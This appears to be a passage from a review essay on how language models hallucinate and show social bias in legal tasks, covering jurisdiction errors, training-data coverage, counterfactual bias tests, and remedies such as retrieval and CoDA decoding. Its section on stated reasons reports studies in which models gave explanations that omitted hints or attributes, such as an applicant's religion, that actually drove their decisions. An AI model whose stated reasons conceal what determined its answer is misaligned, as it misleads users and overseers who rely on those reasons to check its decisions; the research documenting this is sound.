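Tests of current models on smaller legal systems show many errors, but most cover only one country, so they can't compare models' knowledge across countries. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions without internet access. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged from 58% to 90.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest. When the models had to write their own answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1, though this score measures overlap with an expert's answer, not the share of answers that were right. A separate check found that only about half of the models' citations to laws were correct.

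Even within one country, the same model can do much better on one kind of source than another. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that 67% of the models' references to precedents were hallucinated, compared with 15% of their references to statutes. A country's average therefore depends on how many questions require case law. The Colombian and Thai results also aren't comparable, because the Thai figures show only whether the cited sections existed.

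Outside law, *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) found more hallucination in Danish and Icelandic than in English and German. Part of the gap may come from the measurement, because the software that flagged hallucinations probably raised more false alarms in the smaller languages. Models also split unfamiliar words into more tokens, which gives the software more chances to flag something.

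### Choosing the right country's rule

A model that can describe two countries' laws accurately can still apply the wrong one, especially when the user does not say where she is. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* tested seven American and Chinese models on 60 short prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese, under three sets of instructions. A bilingual annotator recorded which country each of the 2,520 answers assumed.

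With no added instructions, the American models based 43% of their answers to Chinese prompts on Chinese law, and the Chinese models based 62% on it. English prompts more often led to a comparison of several countries or a general answer. When the researchers told the models to give a single answer, 75% of the replies to English prompts assumed American law and 53% of the replies to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese law. All seven models showed the same tendency in all three conditions.

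A Norland tenant who writes in Chinese because it is her first language could thus receive an accurate account of the wrong country's law. Most people who write in Chinese live in China, so the language of a question is another clue that often predicts the right answer without determining it. The models may have learned to rely on it from their training data, but the results could also come from the people who rated their responses, hidden instructions from the companies, or differences between the translated prompts. The study cannot separate these causes.

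Naming the jurisdiction in a question helps models a great deal, according to *CrossLex*, which has 6,149 questions on the law of China, California and Germany. The rule may differ in each place. For example, if a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval in China, the minor may be able to cancel it in California, and it may need a parent's consent before or after the purchase in Germany. When a question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 chose the right rule 99.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro always did.

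The models did far worse when they had to match each of the three jurisdictions to its rule from a pool of candidate rules. Claude Opus 4.8 got all three right in 87% of questions, GPT-5.6 in 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 41%. The same models had answered the separate questions almost perfectly, so missing knowledge can't explain the drop. A lawyer who uses a model to compare the law of several states might run into the same problem.

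These results call for caution. The test includes only questions on which three earlier models had agreed about both the answer and the citation, which partly explains the near-perfect scores. This selection should have made the matching questions easy too, so it is odd that GPT-5.6 failed so many of them when GPT-5.5 was one of the models used to select them. A difference in the instructions or scoring might be responsible.

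*CrossLex* found little sign that the leading models do worse on Chinese, Californian or German law than on the other two. Smaller models show a clear gap. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 95% on Chinese law, 90% on Californian and 57% on German. Its developer, a Chinese company, may have trained it on more Chinese and English text than German, but the published results do not include the amounts.

### Is training data the cause?

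None of these studies measured how much text about each court or place was in a model's training data. They used stand-ins such as a court's rank, a case's citations or a state's population, which also vary with other things that affect errors.

Differences in question difficulty alone could produce a gap in accuracy between courts. Suppose a model answers 80% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones correctly, whichever court they concern. If three-quarters of the Supreme Court questions are easy but only a quarter of the district court questions are, the model will score 70% on the Supreme Court and 50% on the district courts, a gap unrelated to how well its training data covers each court. Comparing opinions by age can have the same problem, because old opinions are rarer online and also use unfamiliar language.

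The evidence that coverage matters is strongest in the narrowest comparisons. Prominence made a difference among cases from a single court, and in Sydney the models did better on a national law than on a state one. The results for the D.C. Circuit and Mississippi count against any simple rule that models do better on the law of more prominent or more populous places. Coverage probably explains part of the pattern, but these studies can't show how much.

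A decisive study would need a model whose training corpus is open to search. For each legal rule, researchers would count the texts that state it, *n*, and the texts that state a competing rule, *m*. They would also need a measure of difficulty, *d*, such as how often lawyers get the answer wrong with the statute in front of them. They could then estimate

log(*e*/(1 − *e*)) = *a* + *b* log *n* + *c* log *m* + *gd*

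where *e* is the probability of an error and *a*, *b*, *c* and *g* are constants to be estimated. If coverage prevents errors, *b* will be negative. If competing rules cause them, *c* will be positive.

Model statutes that many states copy are a good source of questions for comparing how well a language model knows different states' law, as Hariri and Ho point out about unemployment insurance. When two states' versions differ only in a number, the questions are about equally hard, even though much more may have been written about one state than the other.

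Even then, some unmeasured difference between well-covered and poorly covered states could explain the result. To rule that out, researchers would have to choose states at random, remove most of their texts from the corpus, and train the model again. Because the choice was random, the states that lost text would not, on average, have more complicated laws than the others. Repeating the experiment with different states would show whether errors increased in whichever states had lost text.

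### Who bears the errors

Dahl and colleagues concluded that the risks were highest for people without lawyers or money, who stood to gain most from free legal help. Their cases usually begin in lower courts, and the models did worse on those courts than on the Supreme Court. These people are also more likely to ask a question that rests on a mistake about the law, and less able to tell when an answer is wrong. In *Place Matters*, housing had the highest error rate of the four subjects, and many tenants have no lawyer.

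This is a reasonable inference, but the studies tested models, not people. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) adds that people without lawyers use everyday words and draw on popular misconceptions, which could plausibly lead to more hallucinations, but it does not measure this effect. Das and colleagues conclude that legal experts' questions generally led to fewer hallucinations than citizens' questions, but their figures show the opposite for most of the systems they tested.

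The case is stronger that some people are less able to catch an error. A lawyer can check an answer in Westlaw or ask a colleague, while a tenant may have only the chatbot. She also can't tell from how an answer sounds whether it is correct. Among the 15 models in the Colombian test, those that scored higher for addressing the question directly tended to score lower for correctness (a rank correlation of −0.46).

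### A legal monoculture

An error rate also doesn't show whether different tools make the same errors. Dahl and colleagues worried about a legal "monoculture", in which many products rely on a few models and pass on the same narrow view of the law. If three tools are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only 0.8%, so comparing their answers helps catch mistakes. If they make the same errors, all three will be wrong on 20%, and their agreement will make a false answer look more reliable.

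In the Colombian results, when models chose a wrong option, they chose the same one 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, less than the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer to 98%. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to shared misconceptions. Similar training data could explain the shared errors, but so could tempting wrong options that law students might also choose.

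Other findings suggest more variety. Llama 2 and PaLM 2 overused different judges. *Place Matters* found that all three models relied on the same law for only about 40% of the problems. Liu and colleagues found that later versions of ChatGPT cited lesser-known cases than GPT-3.5 did, the opposite of a narrowing canon.

The larger fear is that the law will come to rest on fewer precedents. If chatbots keep suggesting the same cases, lawyers may cite those more often, and their briefs and the resulting judgments may become training data for the next models. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would have to compare the range of cases courts cite before and after lawyers adopt the same chatbots.

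## Does social bias make a model less faithful to the case file?

Suppose a lawyer gives a model a document saying that a wealthy landlord broke a window, and the model blames the poor tenant. Social bias might explain this error. Gaps in the training data may explain some errors about obscure courts, but not this one, because the lawyer supplied the facts. Researchers can test for social bias by changing only the people in a text.

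### Swapping the people in a story

Zhang and colleagues did this with short everyday scenes modelled on BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), an older test of stereotypes. In one scene from their Bias Intervention Dataset, two neighbours (Persons A and B) and a friend with a guitar (Person C) receive distressing news. Person A has post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and Person B has wavy hair. Person A has to keep the other neighbour calm to stop her from breaking the coffee table. The model must then say whether Person A, B, C or D reacted violently.

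The expected answer is Person B. This version is anti-stereotype because it reverses the belief that people with PTSD are violent. Swapping the attributes, so that the neighbour with wavy hair calms the one with PTSD, makes the text pro-stereotype. In the non-stereotype version, both neighbours have the same attribute. The story is otherwise identical, so any difference in errors between versions must come from the attributes.

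The four options separate two kinds of mistake. A model that answers "Person A" has confused the two neighbours, and Zhang and colleagues call this an unfairness hallucination. They call it a common hallucination if the model picks Person C or D.

This item is flawed because, strictly speaking, nobody in the story reacts violently; Person A is there to prevent it. In BBQ, the model could answer that the text does not settle the question, but the new dataset has no such option. All three versions of the item share the flaw, but it may still exaggerate the effect of the stereotype, since an unclear question leaves more room for assumptions.

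To decide whether two versions differ by more than chance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores every pair of texts on which the model did equally well or badly. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which it misread only the first text, and *c* the number in which it misread only the second. The test statistic is

*X* = (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose a model misreads only the anti-stereotype text in 60 pairs and only the pro-stereotype text in 30. Then *X* is 900/90, or 10, which chance would rarely produce. With 33 and 27 pairs, *X* would be 0.6.

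The seven models tested included GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and several open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. All seven misread anti-stereotype texts most often and pro-stereotype texts least often. Five misread more than 12% of the anti-stereotype texts. GPT-4o-mini's error rate stayed below 6% on every version, while that of Llama-3.2, the smallest model, exceeded 20%.

The dataset covers five kinds of bias: age, disability, socioeconomic status, religion and gender. Testing seven models on three pairings of versions for each kind gives 105 comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues count 85 of them as significant. Sorting the published values by direction gives the following.

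| Versions compared | Significant, in the expected direction | Significant, in the opposite direction | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-stereotype and anti-stereotype | 32 | 0 | 3 |
| Non-stereotype and anti-stereotype | 34 | 0 | 1 |
| Non-stereotype and pro-stereotype | 18 | 2 | 15 |

These add up to 86 significant results, one more than the paper's total. The two in the opposite direction came from GPT-4o-mini on gender and Llama-3.2 on disability. Both models made more mistakes there when the text fitted the stereotype than when it involved none. So there is strong, consistent evidence that text contradicting a stereotype causes misreadings, but only patchy evidence that text fitting one prevents them.

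The test statistics are a poor guide to the size of the effect, because doubling the number of pairs would double *X* even if the model's error rates stayed the same. But *X* cannot exceed the difference between *b* and *c*, so it gives a minimum for that difference. GPT-4o-mini's value for disability was 138.7 when non-stereotype texts were compared with anti-stereotype texts, so it misread only the anti-stereotype text in at least 139 more pairs than it misread only the non-stereotype text. A model with a low overall error rate can therefore still show a large effect for one group.

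The paper is also inconsistent about how many items it used. The text gives 11,032, but the table lists 1,594 gender items as 13.46% of the total, which implies about 11,840. This discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion. It matters more that the items are not independent, because the researchers filled the same templates with many different attributes. The test therefore overstates how certain the results are.

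Zhang and colleagues then measured the models' confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in an answer:

confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the confidence is about 0.87. On average, the models were most confident in correct answers, slightly less confident in unfairness hallucinations, and much less confident in common hallucinations. A filter that flags low-confidence answers would miss many unfairness hallucinations, just as it would miss the confident errors about Wang and colleagues' imaginary people. However, the unfairness category includes every confusion of the two people, even one that goes against the stereotype, so its average confidence does not isolate errors that a stereotype caused.

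A later experiment suggests that stereotypes matter more when a text is hard to read. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) added mistakes typical of second-language writers to WinoBias, a test in which a model works out which of two workers a pronoun refers to. At an error level of 30%, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.8 percentage points on sentences that fitted a gender stereotype and by 8.7 to 11.3 points on those that contradicted one. On MMLU, a general knowledge test with no demographic content, it fell by only 2.9 to 4.6 points. So a witness statement in imperfect English may be riskier to summarise than a polished one if the facts in it are unexpected.

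### From the text to the training data

Zhang and colleagues describe social bias as a cause of hallucination, but they varied the text in the prompt, not the models' training data. Their experiment shows that models misread surprising stories more often. The natural explanation is that the models learned from their training text which stories are likely, but other explanations are possible, such as the preferences of the people who rated the models' answers. The scenes are also only a few sentences long, whereas a case file may run to thousands of pages, and newer models have replaced all seven they tested.

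In an older study, *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies and replaced each person's name with one from another country. One paragraph described Antoine Richard, a French sprinter who had won the national 100-metre title five times. The researchers renamed him Naoki Tsukahara and changed nothing else, keeping the statement that he was from France. BART, a summarisation model of the time, wrote that Tsukahara "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother".

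A summary counted as a hallucination if it gave the nationality associated with the substituted name instead of the one in the text. BART did this in 27.1% of summaries with Asian names, 13.1% with European names, 3.7% with African names and 2.8% with names from the Americas. PEGASUS, which mostly copies phrases from its source, had much lower rates but also did worst on Asian names (4.6%).

To find the source of the errors, Ladhak and colleagues tested both models as they were before summarisation training. They gave each model a name in the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of …" and checked whether its top guess was the right country. BART was right for 71% of the Asian names and 14% of those from the Americas. Across the countries in the dataset, the better a model guessed nationality from a name alone, the more often it later hallucinated that nationality, with a rank correlation of about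 0.8 for both models.

Further training on different news articles and adjusting fewer of BART's parameters each made such errors rarer. But the same countries still had the most hallucinations, which suggests that the association came from the earlier, general training and not from the example summaries.

Ladhak and colleagues left open what in the general training produced the effect. Writers may mention an Asian person's origins more often than other people's, which would be a form of stereotyping. Another possible explanation is that some names predict nationality better than others. Most people with Vietnamese names come from one country, whereas Swahili is a national language of both Kenya and Tanzania. Certain names may also be easier to recognise from their spelling. If either of the last two explanations is right, the model has learned an accurate pattern and applied it to an exception,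 so the cause would be a spurious correlation without any prejudice in the data.

The rates also depend heavily on the model. Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, repeated the test with BART and with Flan-T5, a model trained to follow many kinds of instruction. BART hallucinated a nationality in 5.6% of summaries and Flan-T5 in 0.8%. Asian names still had the highest rate with both models, at 13.4% and 2.4%. Both models predate the chatbots that lawyers use, and nobody has run this test on court documents.

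Bias in a legal model may come more from its specialised training than from its general training, though the evidence for this comes from a different kind of task. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) studied models that sort texts into categories. Reducing a model's stereotypes before its specialised training did little to reduce discrimination afterwards, and biases in the specialised data better explained the remaining disparities. A legal publisher that adapts a general model to its own archive could therefore add new associations that a test of the general model would not reveal.

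### A biased verdict and a misread fact

Bias in a legal answer may come from the document. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) distinguishes bias already in the input from bias that the summariser adds. Only added bias makes a summary unfaithful.

A model can also be biased without getting any facts wrong. Suppose it correctly reports that a landlord broke the window and recommends that he pay $200, but would have recommended $600 if he were poor. Checking the answer against the file would not reveal this bias, because every statement about the file is accurate. The recommendation is also not a hallucination by the definition used here, because it is not a statement of fact.

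The largest study of social bias in legal material, *LLMs on Trial* (2025), concerns verdicts. Hu, Xue and colleagues built its dataset, JudiFair, from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They changed one of 65 attributes at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial, which produced 177,100 versions of the case facts. They left out combinations in which the attribute matters in law, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case, and asked 16 models how many months in prison each defendant should serve.

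In their main analysis, which covers 15 of the models with randomness set to its minimum, changing a legally irrelevant attribute changed the sentence in roughly 15% to 18% of the judgments. Some of that is noise without a direction. To find systematic effects, Hu and colleagues compared versions of the same judgment with one another and tested 96 attribute values for each model. Some of these tests will come out significant by luck, so they calculated the probability of getting at least *k* significant results from *N* tests at threshold τ:

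*p* = Σ C(*N*, *l*) τ^*l* (1 − τ)^(*N*−*l*), summed from *l* = *k* to *N*

Here C(*N*, *l*) is the number of ways to choose *l* tests out of *N*. With 96 tests and a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about five significant results on average, and ten or more only about 2% of the time. Fourteen of the 15 models had more significant results than chance could plausibly explain.

Where an effect appeared, it tended to match the disparities that researchers have found among human judges. The models usually gave women shorter sentences than men, and they gave defendants with a rural household registration longer sentences than those with an urban one. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones also showed more bias, as one would expect if they had learned both sentencing and bias from judgments. But some models also responded to the parties' sexual orientation, which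 Chinese judgments seldom mention. Hu and colleagues conclude that judicial records are not the only source of the bias.

Court level was among the attributes with the most widespread effects. Higher courts handle more serious crimes, so a model could learn to associate them with longer sentences and apply that pattern even when the facts of the case are the same. This would be a spurious correlation that doesn't involve a social group.

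None of the models was close to usable for sentencing. Their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average. Most of the models were small or medium-sized, and newer ones did not do better than older ones. The one reasoning model, from DeepSeek, was not noticeably fairer than the rest.

JudiFair records only the length of the sentence in months. If a model gives a rural defendant a longer sentence, it may have used the correct facts and treated them more harshly, or it may have relied on a previous conviction that is not in the file. To tell these apart, researchers would have to prompt each model to list the facts as well as the sentence, then check whether the listed facts also changed with the defendant's background.

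### Hallucination and bias in one test

*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test based on Korean court decisions, measures hallucination, omission and demographic bias in the same 13 models. Its 1,414 items cover eight kinds of failure. For each item, a model reads a legal text and a prepared statement about it, and must reply "yes" if the statement is acceptable and "no" if not. Three Korean attorneys reviewed the labels.

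In one case, the Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because the plaintiff lacked the mental capacity to understand it. One statement tests hallucination by falsely saying that the court upheld the decision below and treated capacity as a fixed IQ score. Another tests omission by giving the right outcome but leaving out why the Supreme Court rejected the lower court's reasoning. To test bias, the researchers made a second version of the decision that explicitly identifies the plaintiff as a woman. The model gets credit only if it judges the statement correctly for both versions.

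Omission was the most common failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average omission score was 0.45. The best model on omission, from the Korean company KT, reached only 0.614, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.933 on hallucination. A model that accepts a summary with a missing argument may also leave arguments out of the summaries it writes, although the test did not require the models to write.

Models that hallucinate more also tend to have worse bias scores. The rank correlation across all 13 models is about 0.80, with GPT-5.4 best on both measures and the same two models worst. But the bias score requires right answers, so a model that reads Korean law badly will look biased. One of the weakest models, A.X 3.1 Light, answered "yes" to every question in the test. It has the worst bias score, even though changing the plaintiff's sex could not have changed its answer.

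The published figures allow a fairer comparison for six models. Strict accuracy is the share of statements that a model judged correctly for both versions of the decision. Average accuracy also gives half credit for statements it judged correctly for only one version. Doubling the difference between the two measures gives the share of statements on which the model's answer changed when the attribute changed.

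| Model | Hallucination score | Omission score | Bias score | Answers that changed with the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 0.533 | 0.845 | 8.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.889 | 0.470 | 0.756 | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.883 | 0.508 | 0.839 | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.843 | 0.487 | 0.784 | 10.4% |
| KT's Mi:dm 2.0 | 0.833 | 0.614 | 0.670 | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 0.826 | 0.459 | 0.781 | 7.6% |

The link disappears by this measure, with a rank correlation close to zero between avoiding hallucinations and giving stable answers. GPT-5.4, the best of the six models at avoiding hallucinations, changed its answers more often than three of the others. TriBench-Ko therefore shows that weak models do badly at both tasks, but not that models prone to hallucination are more biased.

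These percentages are based on 177 statements from 28 source items, so the gap between the highest and the lowest is about eight statements. The test also has no control in which the researchers make an equally small but socially neutral change, such as the colour of a car. The models nearly always repeated their answers when given an identical prompt, which rules out pure randomness, but they might respond differently to any change of wording.

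The four models with the highest overall accuracy did worst on changes of gender, scoring between 0.65 and 0.70, compared with 0.8 to 1.0 for nationality. Every score in this breakdown is a multiple of 0.05, which suggests that each is based on very few statements.

The two legal studies do not settle whether social bias makes a model less faithful to the case file. JudiFair varies social attributes on a large scale but does not check whether a model read the facts correctly, while TriBench-Ko checks the reading but has few items on bias. Researchers could fill this gap by applying Zhang and colleagues' design to real case files. They could take a judgment in which one person injured another, swap the two people's attributes, and ask each model who did what.

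### Do the stated reasons disclose the bias?

Lawyers usually want reasons along with an answer, and models readily give them. An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that determined the model's answer. This is separate from faithfulness to a source, to the training data or to the law. A stated reason can describe the case file accurately even if it isn't what produced the answer.

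Turpin and colleagues tested models on questions from BBQ in 2023. According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), they found that models often gave stereotyped answers and then justified them step by step without mentioning the attribute that had influenced them. For example, if a model blames a person with PTSD, its explanation might cite where that person was standing and leave out the PTSD.

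Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, do not necessarily solve the problem. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave such models questions that included a hint about the answer. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), the models seldom mentioned the hint even when it had clearly influenced them. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews later studies, whose results are mixed. In one, reasoning models disclosed a user's suggestion much more often than other models did. In another, on 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

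Hints are artificial, but models also fail to mention social attributes that influence their decisions in realistic tasks. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job interviews, loans and university places. They wrote two versions of each application that differed in one attribute and used McNemar's test to compare the decisions. An attribute counted as an unstated bias if it had a significant effect and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

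Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. In the rejection, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, but in the approval, it said that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

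Both explanations of the loan decision used the right ratio, so checking them against the file would have found nothing wrong. Only comparing the two revealed the influence of religion, and a real applicant can't make that comparison because they see only one decision.

Effects of this kind were small. In the hiring task, the unstated effects of sex and race all favoured women and Black candidates, by roughly three to five percentage points. If training on old text were the only cause, one would expect many of them to disadvantage these groups, so later training may have played a part. About a third of the detected effects had confidence intervals that included zero. Other possible biases were left off the list mainly because the models often cited the attribute.

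*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. It also argues that searching for particular words can mislead, because a model may mention a cue that had no effect. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) describes cases in which the written reasoning leads to the right answer but the model then gives a different, biased one. A careful reader could catch this error because the answer does not follow from the reasoning.

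The legal equivalent is an authority that a model cites but does not use. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested seven open models on court decisions and contracts. When the models had to name the governing authority, they named the right one in 67% to 100% of answers. The study then replaced the authority with an unrelated one and kept the facts the same. The verdict changed in 30% to 77% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, and in at most 22% on CaseHOLD, a test about the holdings of American cases.

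The paper reasonably concludes that naming an authority is poor evidence that the verdict depended on it. But an unchanged verdict is not always a fault, because a good lawyer who saw a fishing regulation in place of the deposit statute would keep the conclusion and object to the citation.

Outsiders cannot read the full reasoning of some commercial models. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested a closed model on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and found that its developer charged for a substantial amount of reasoning that it never showed. The model also tended to predict the most common outcome, so it could assess the arguments fluently while basing its conclusion more on how such cases usually end than on those arguments.

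This matters most where the law requires a decision-maker to give reasons. A judge's written reasons let the losing party see what to challenge and let a higher court check the decision. Suppose a Norland judge adopts an AI draft that rejects a tenant's evidence as "inconsistent", when the same evidence from a wealthier tenant would have passed. The appeal will be about consistency, and the bias will not come up. Gultekin-Várkonyi argues that European rules on automated decisions and human oversight depend on people being able to examine an AI system's output. If professionals trust fluent text instead, she argues, these guarantees become a formality.

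Lenders in the United States have a similar duty under Regulation B, a federal rule that requires them to state the principal reasons for refusing credit. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that if several reasons would each have been enough for a refusal, correcting one that the lender cited does not change the decision. An undisclosed bias could have the same effect. An applicant told that she has too much debt might spend a year paying it off, apply again, and be refused because of the bias.

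## Which remedies reduce legal errors, and do they work when bias is the cause?

Most remedies for hallucination are suited to cases where a model lacks the information to answer correctly. A biased model may instead give a wrong answer with high confidence. A remedy can therefore reduce the overall error rate while barely reducing the errors caused by bias.

### Retrieval

Searching a database most directly addresses coverage skew, because it supplies law the model never learned. When Hariri and Ho gave models state law to read, scores rose far more for Idaho than for California. Searching can also correct errors of association. In the test with pairs of similar scientists, six of the eight set-ups made no errors once the prompt contained both scientists' profiles.

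But databases have gaps too. Of the opinions that Liu and colleagues' citation-checking systems retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. CourtListener, the free database they used, also doesn't record whether a precedent is still good law, so a tool built on it could return an overruled case without warning.

Search ranking can also reproduce the skew. Suppose an index holds 5,000 pages on Eastmark's deposit deadline and 100 on Norland's, and the search engine scores them all equally relevant because they differ by one word. The chance that the top ten results include nothing from Norland is about (5,000/5,100)¹⁰, or 82%. Restricting the search to Norland solves this if the user has said where she is.

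A model may answer from its training data even when the prompt contains the right text. The NQ-Swap test measures this by replacing the answer in a document with a different name and then asking a question about the document. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues, Llama 2 gave the document's answer 8.5% of the time and Mistral 7B 12.6%. Both are small models from 2023, and the test accepts only exact matches. Newer models are much better at reading court opinions, but they still make mistakes about who said what. Demir and Canbaz wrote false claims that credited a dissent with the majority's holding, or the reverse. Given the whole opinion, seven models identified an average of 86% of these claims as false.

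Retrieval does not correct a summary that blames a poor tenant for the landlord's broken window, because the lawyer's document already contained the facts.

### Asking the same question ten times

A model that is guessing should give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. *Place Matters* asked each model each question ten times and counted how many responses matched the most common one word for word. Answers that recurred more often were less likely to contain a hallucination. The rank correlation between this count and the hallucination rate was −0.89 across all three models. It was −0.93 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and −0.88 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only −0.60 for GPT-4o, which is not significant at the 5% level.

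These figures compare at most ten groups of answers, one for each level of agreement. They show that the average error rate falls as agreement rises, but not that a lawyer can trust a particular answer because it appeared ten times. In the same study, all 32 answers that cited the New South Wales tenancy act contained a hallucination, so agreement could not have identified one without a hallucination.

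Wang and colleagues found that checking whether repeated answers agree fails to flag errors when a correlation is strong, because the model repeats the same wrong answer. This is compatible with the result from *Place Matters* if most errors are guesses and a minority come from misleading associations. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right, 340 are wrong guesses and 60 are association errors. Association errors then make up 15% of all errors, close to the 16% that Cheang and colleagues measured in one older model. Suppose also that 80% of the right answers, 5% of the wrong guesses and 90% of the association errors recur in at least eight out of ten samples.

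| | Recur in at least 8 of 10 | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 480 | 120 |
| Wrong guesses | 17 | 323 |
| Errors of association | 54 | 6 |
| Share that are wrong | 13% | 73% |

Agreement correlates strongly with correctness in this example, but three-quarters of the errors that survive the filter come from association. If the lawyer asks only about Norland's deadline, where a neighbour's rule is far better known, nearly every error may come from association, and the filter will pass almost all of them.

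Choosing the most consistent of several answers can increase errors. When Zhang, Li and colleagues tried this on facts overshadowed by more common ones, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 41.4% to 40.2% on the dates of events and from 20.8% to 16.4% on random tokens. They suggest that this method reinforces the popular answer.

Asking several models helps if they make different mistakes. Demir and Canbaz tested seven models on 3,396 claims about court opinions, and all seven were wrong on only eight claims, which they take as a reason to combine models. But on 158 claims at least four models were wrong, so a majority vote would be right on 95.3% of the claims, less than the best model's 97%.

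### Training models to decline

Developers can train a model to answer "I don't know", but this works better on guesses than on learned errors. Wang and colleagues' models declined less often as the surname pattern grew stronger, and Cheang and colleagues' model still answered two-thirds of the questions it would get wrong through association.

Scoring that penalises wrong guesses has the same limitation. A model that gives "fourteen days" a probability of 95% will answer even if a wrong answer loses 18 points. A penalty applied during training could lower that confidence, but only if the training questions include enough exceptions like Norland's. Otherwise, the model keeps earning points by following the common rule.

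Abstention also replaces unequal error rates with unequal access to answers. Suppose a model knows 90% of Eastmark's rules and 50% of Norland's and always declines when it doesn't know. It never hallucinates in either state, but people get an answer 90% of the time in Eastmark and only 50% of the time in Norland. For a tenant, getting no answer is much safer than getting a false deadline, but it leaves her without help. Liu and colleagues propose that free chatbots not good enough for legal work should either abstain or pass the question to a more advanced model, which would partly address this problem.

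Abstention probably also misses many errors caused by social bias, because models that confuse two people in a story tend to do so confidently.

### Changing the training data

If skewed data causes errors, the obvious remedy is to correct it. The experiments on overshadowing and surnames already test this, because each included less skewed versions, and the models did better on them.

For Norland's deadline, a developer could show the model each of the 100 Norland pages ten times during training. The ratio of Eastmark pages to Norland pages would fall from 50 to 5. Under the log-linear law, with the invented constants used earlier, the relative hallucination rate would fall from 0.51 to 0.3 × log₁₀ 5, or 0.21. This assumes that a repeated page counts as much as a new one, which the log-linear law does not establish. The calculation also covers only one rule in one state, and a developer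 would have to find thousands of such pairs. The extra Norland text would also take training time away from other uses.

Counterfactual data breaks a misleading link by adding examples that contradict it. Such examples are easy to write about imaginary people. But if one judge wrote 90% of Norland's housing decisions, a developer cannot balance the record by writing judgments for other judges, because those would be fake cases. The developer could instead train the model more often on the real decisions by other judges, if there are enough of them.

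Breaking a link also removes useful information when the link is usually right. A model that no longer connects the judge with housing cases can't make a guess that was right nine times in ten. Losing that guess is worthwhile for a lawyer who needs the author of one particular decision, provided that the model then declines to answer. But someone who wants to know which judge is likely to hear her case needs that pattern.

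Wang and colleagues mention existing methods that remove very similar training examples or intervene on the causes of a shortcut. They judge that these methods work only in particular contexts and that it is unclear how well they perform under strong correlations.

### Correcting the answer as the model writes it

A cheaper approach leaves the model alone and changes how it chooses its words. Zhang, Li and colleagues designed a method called CoDA for facts that the model has learned but that a more common fact overshadows. The method hides one part of the prompt at a time and checks how much the model's predictions change. If hiding "Norland" makes little difference, the model was probably ignoring it. CoDA then gives each candidate word *y* the score

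log *p*(*y* | *X*) − log *p*(*y* | *X′*)

where *X* is the full prompt and *X′* is the prompt with that part hidden. The score rewards words that become more likely because of the detail the model was neglecting. Here is how it might work for Norland, with invented probabilities.

| Next word | Full question | "Norland" hidden | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| fourteen | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| thirty | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 |

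Ordinary decoding picks "fourteen" because it has the higher probability, 0.60. CoDA picks "thirty", whose probability rises sixfold when the state's name is visible. To avoid picking absurd words just because their denominator is tiny, the method considers only words at least 1% as likely as the top candidate.

The gains were large, although many answers remained wrong. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the right one.

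| Test | Model | Ordinary decoding | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadowed dates | Llama 2 | 41.4 | 65.0 |
| Overshadowed dates | Mistral | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Overshadowed random tokens | Llama 2 | 20.8 | 46.8 |
| Overshadowed random tokens | Mistral | 21.6 | 49.5 |
| Document that contradicts memory (NQ-Swap) | Llama 2 | 8.5 | 26.8 |
| Document that contradicts memory (NQ-Swap) | Mistral | 12.6 | 27.7 |

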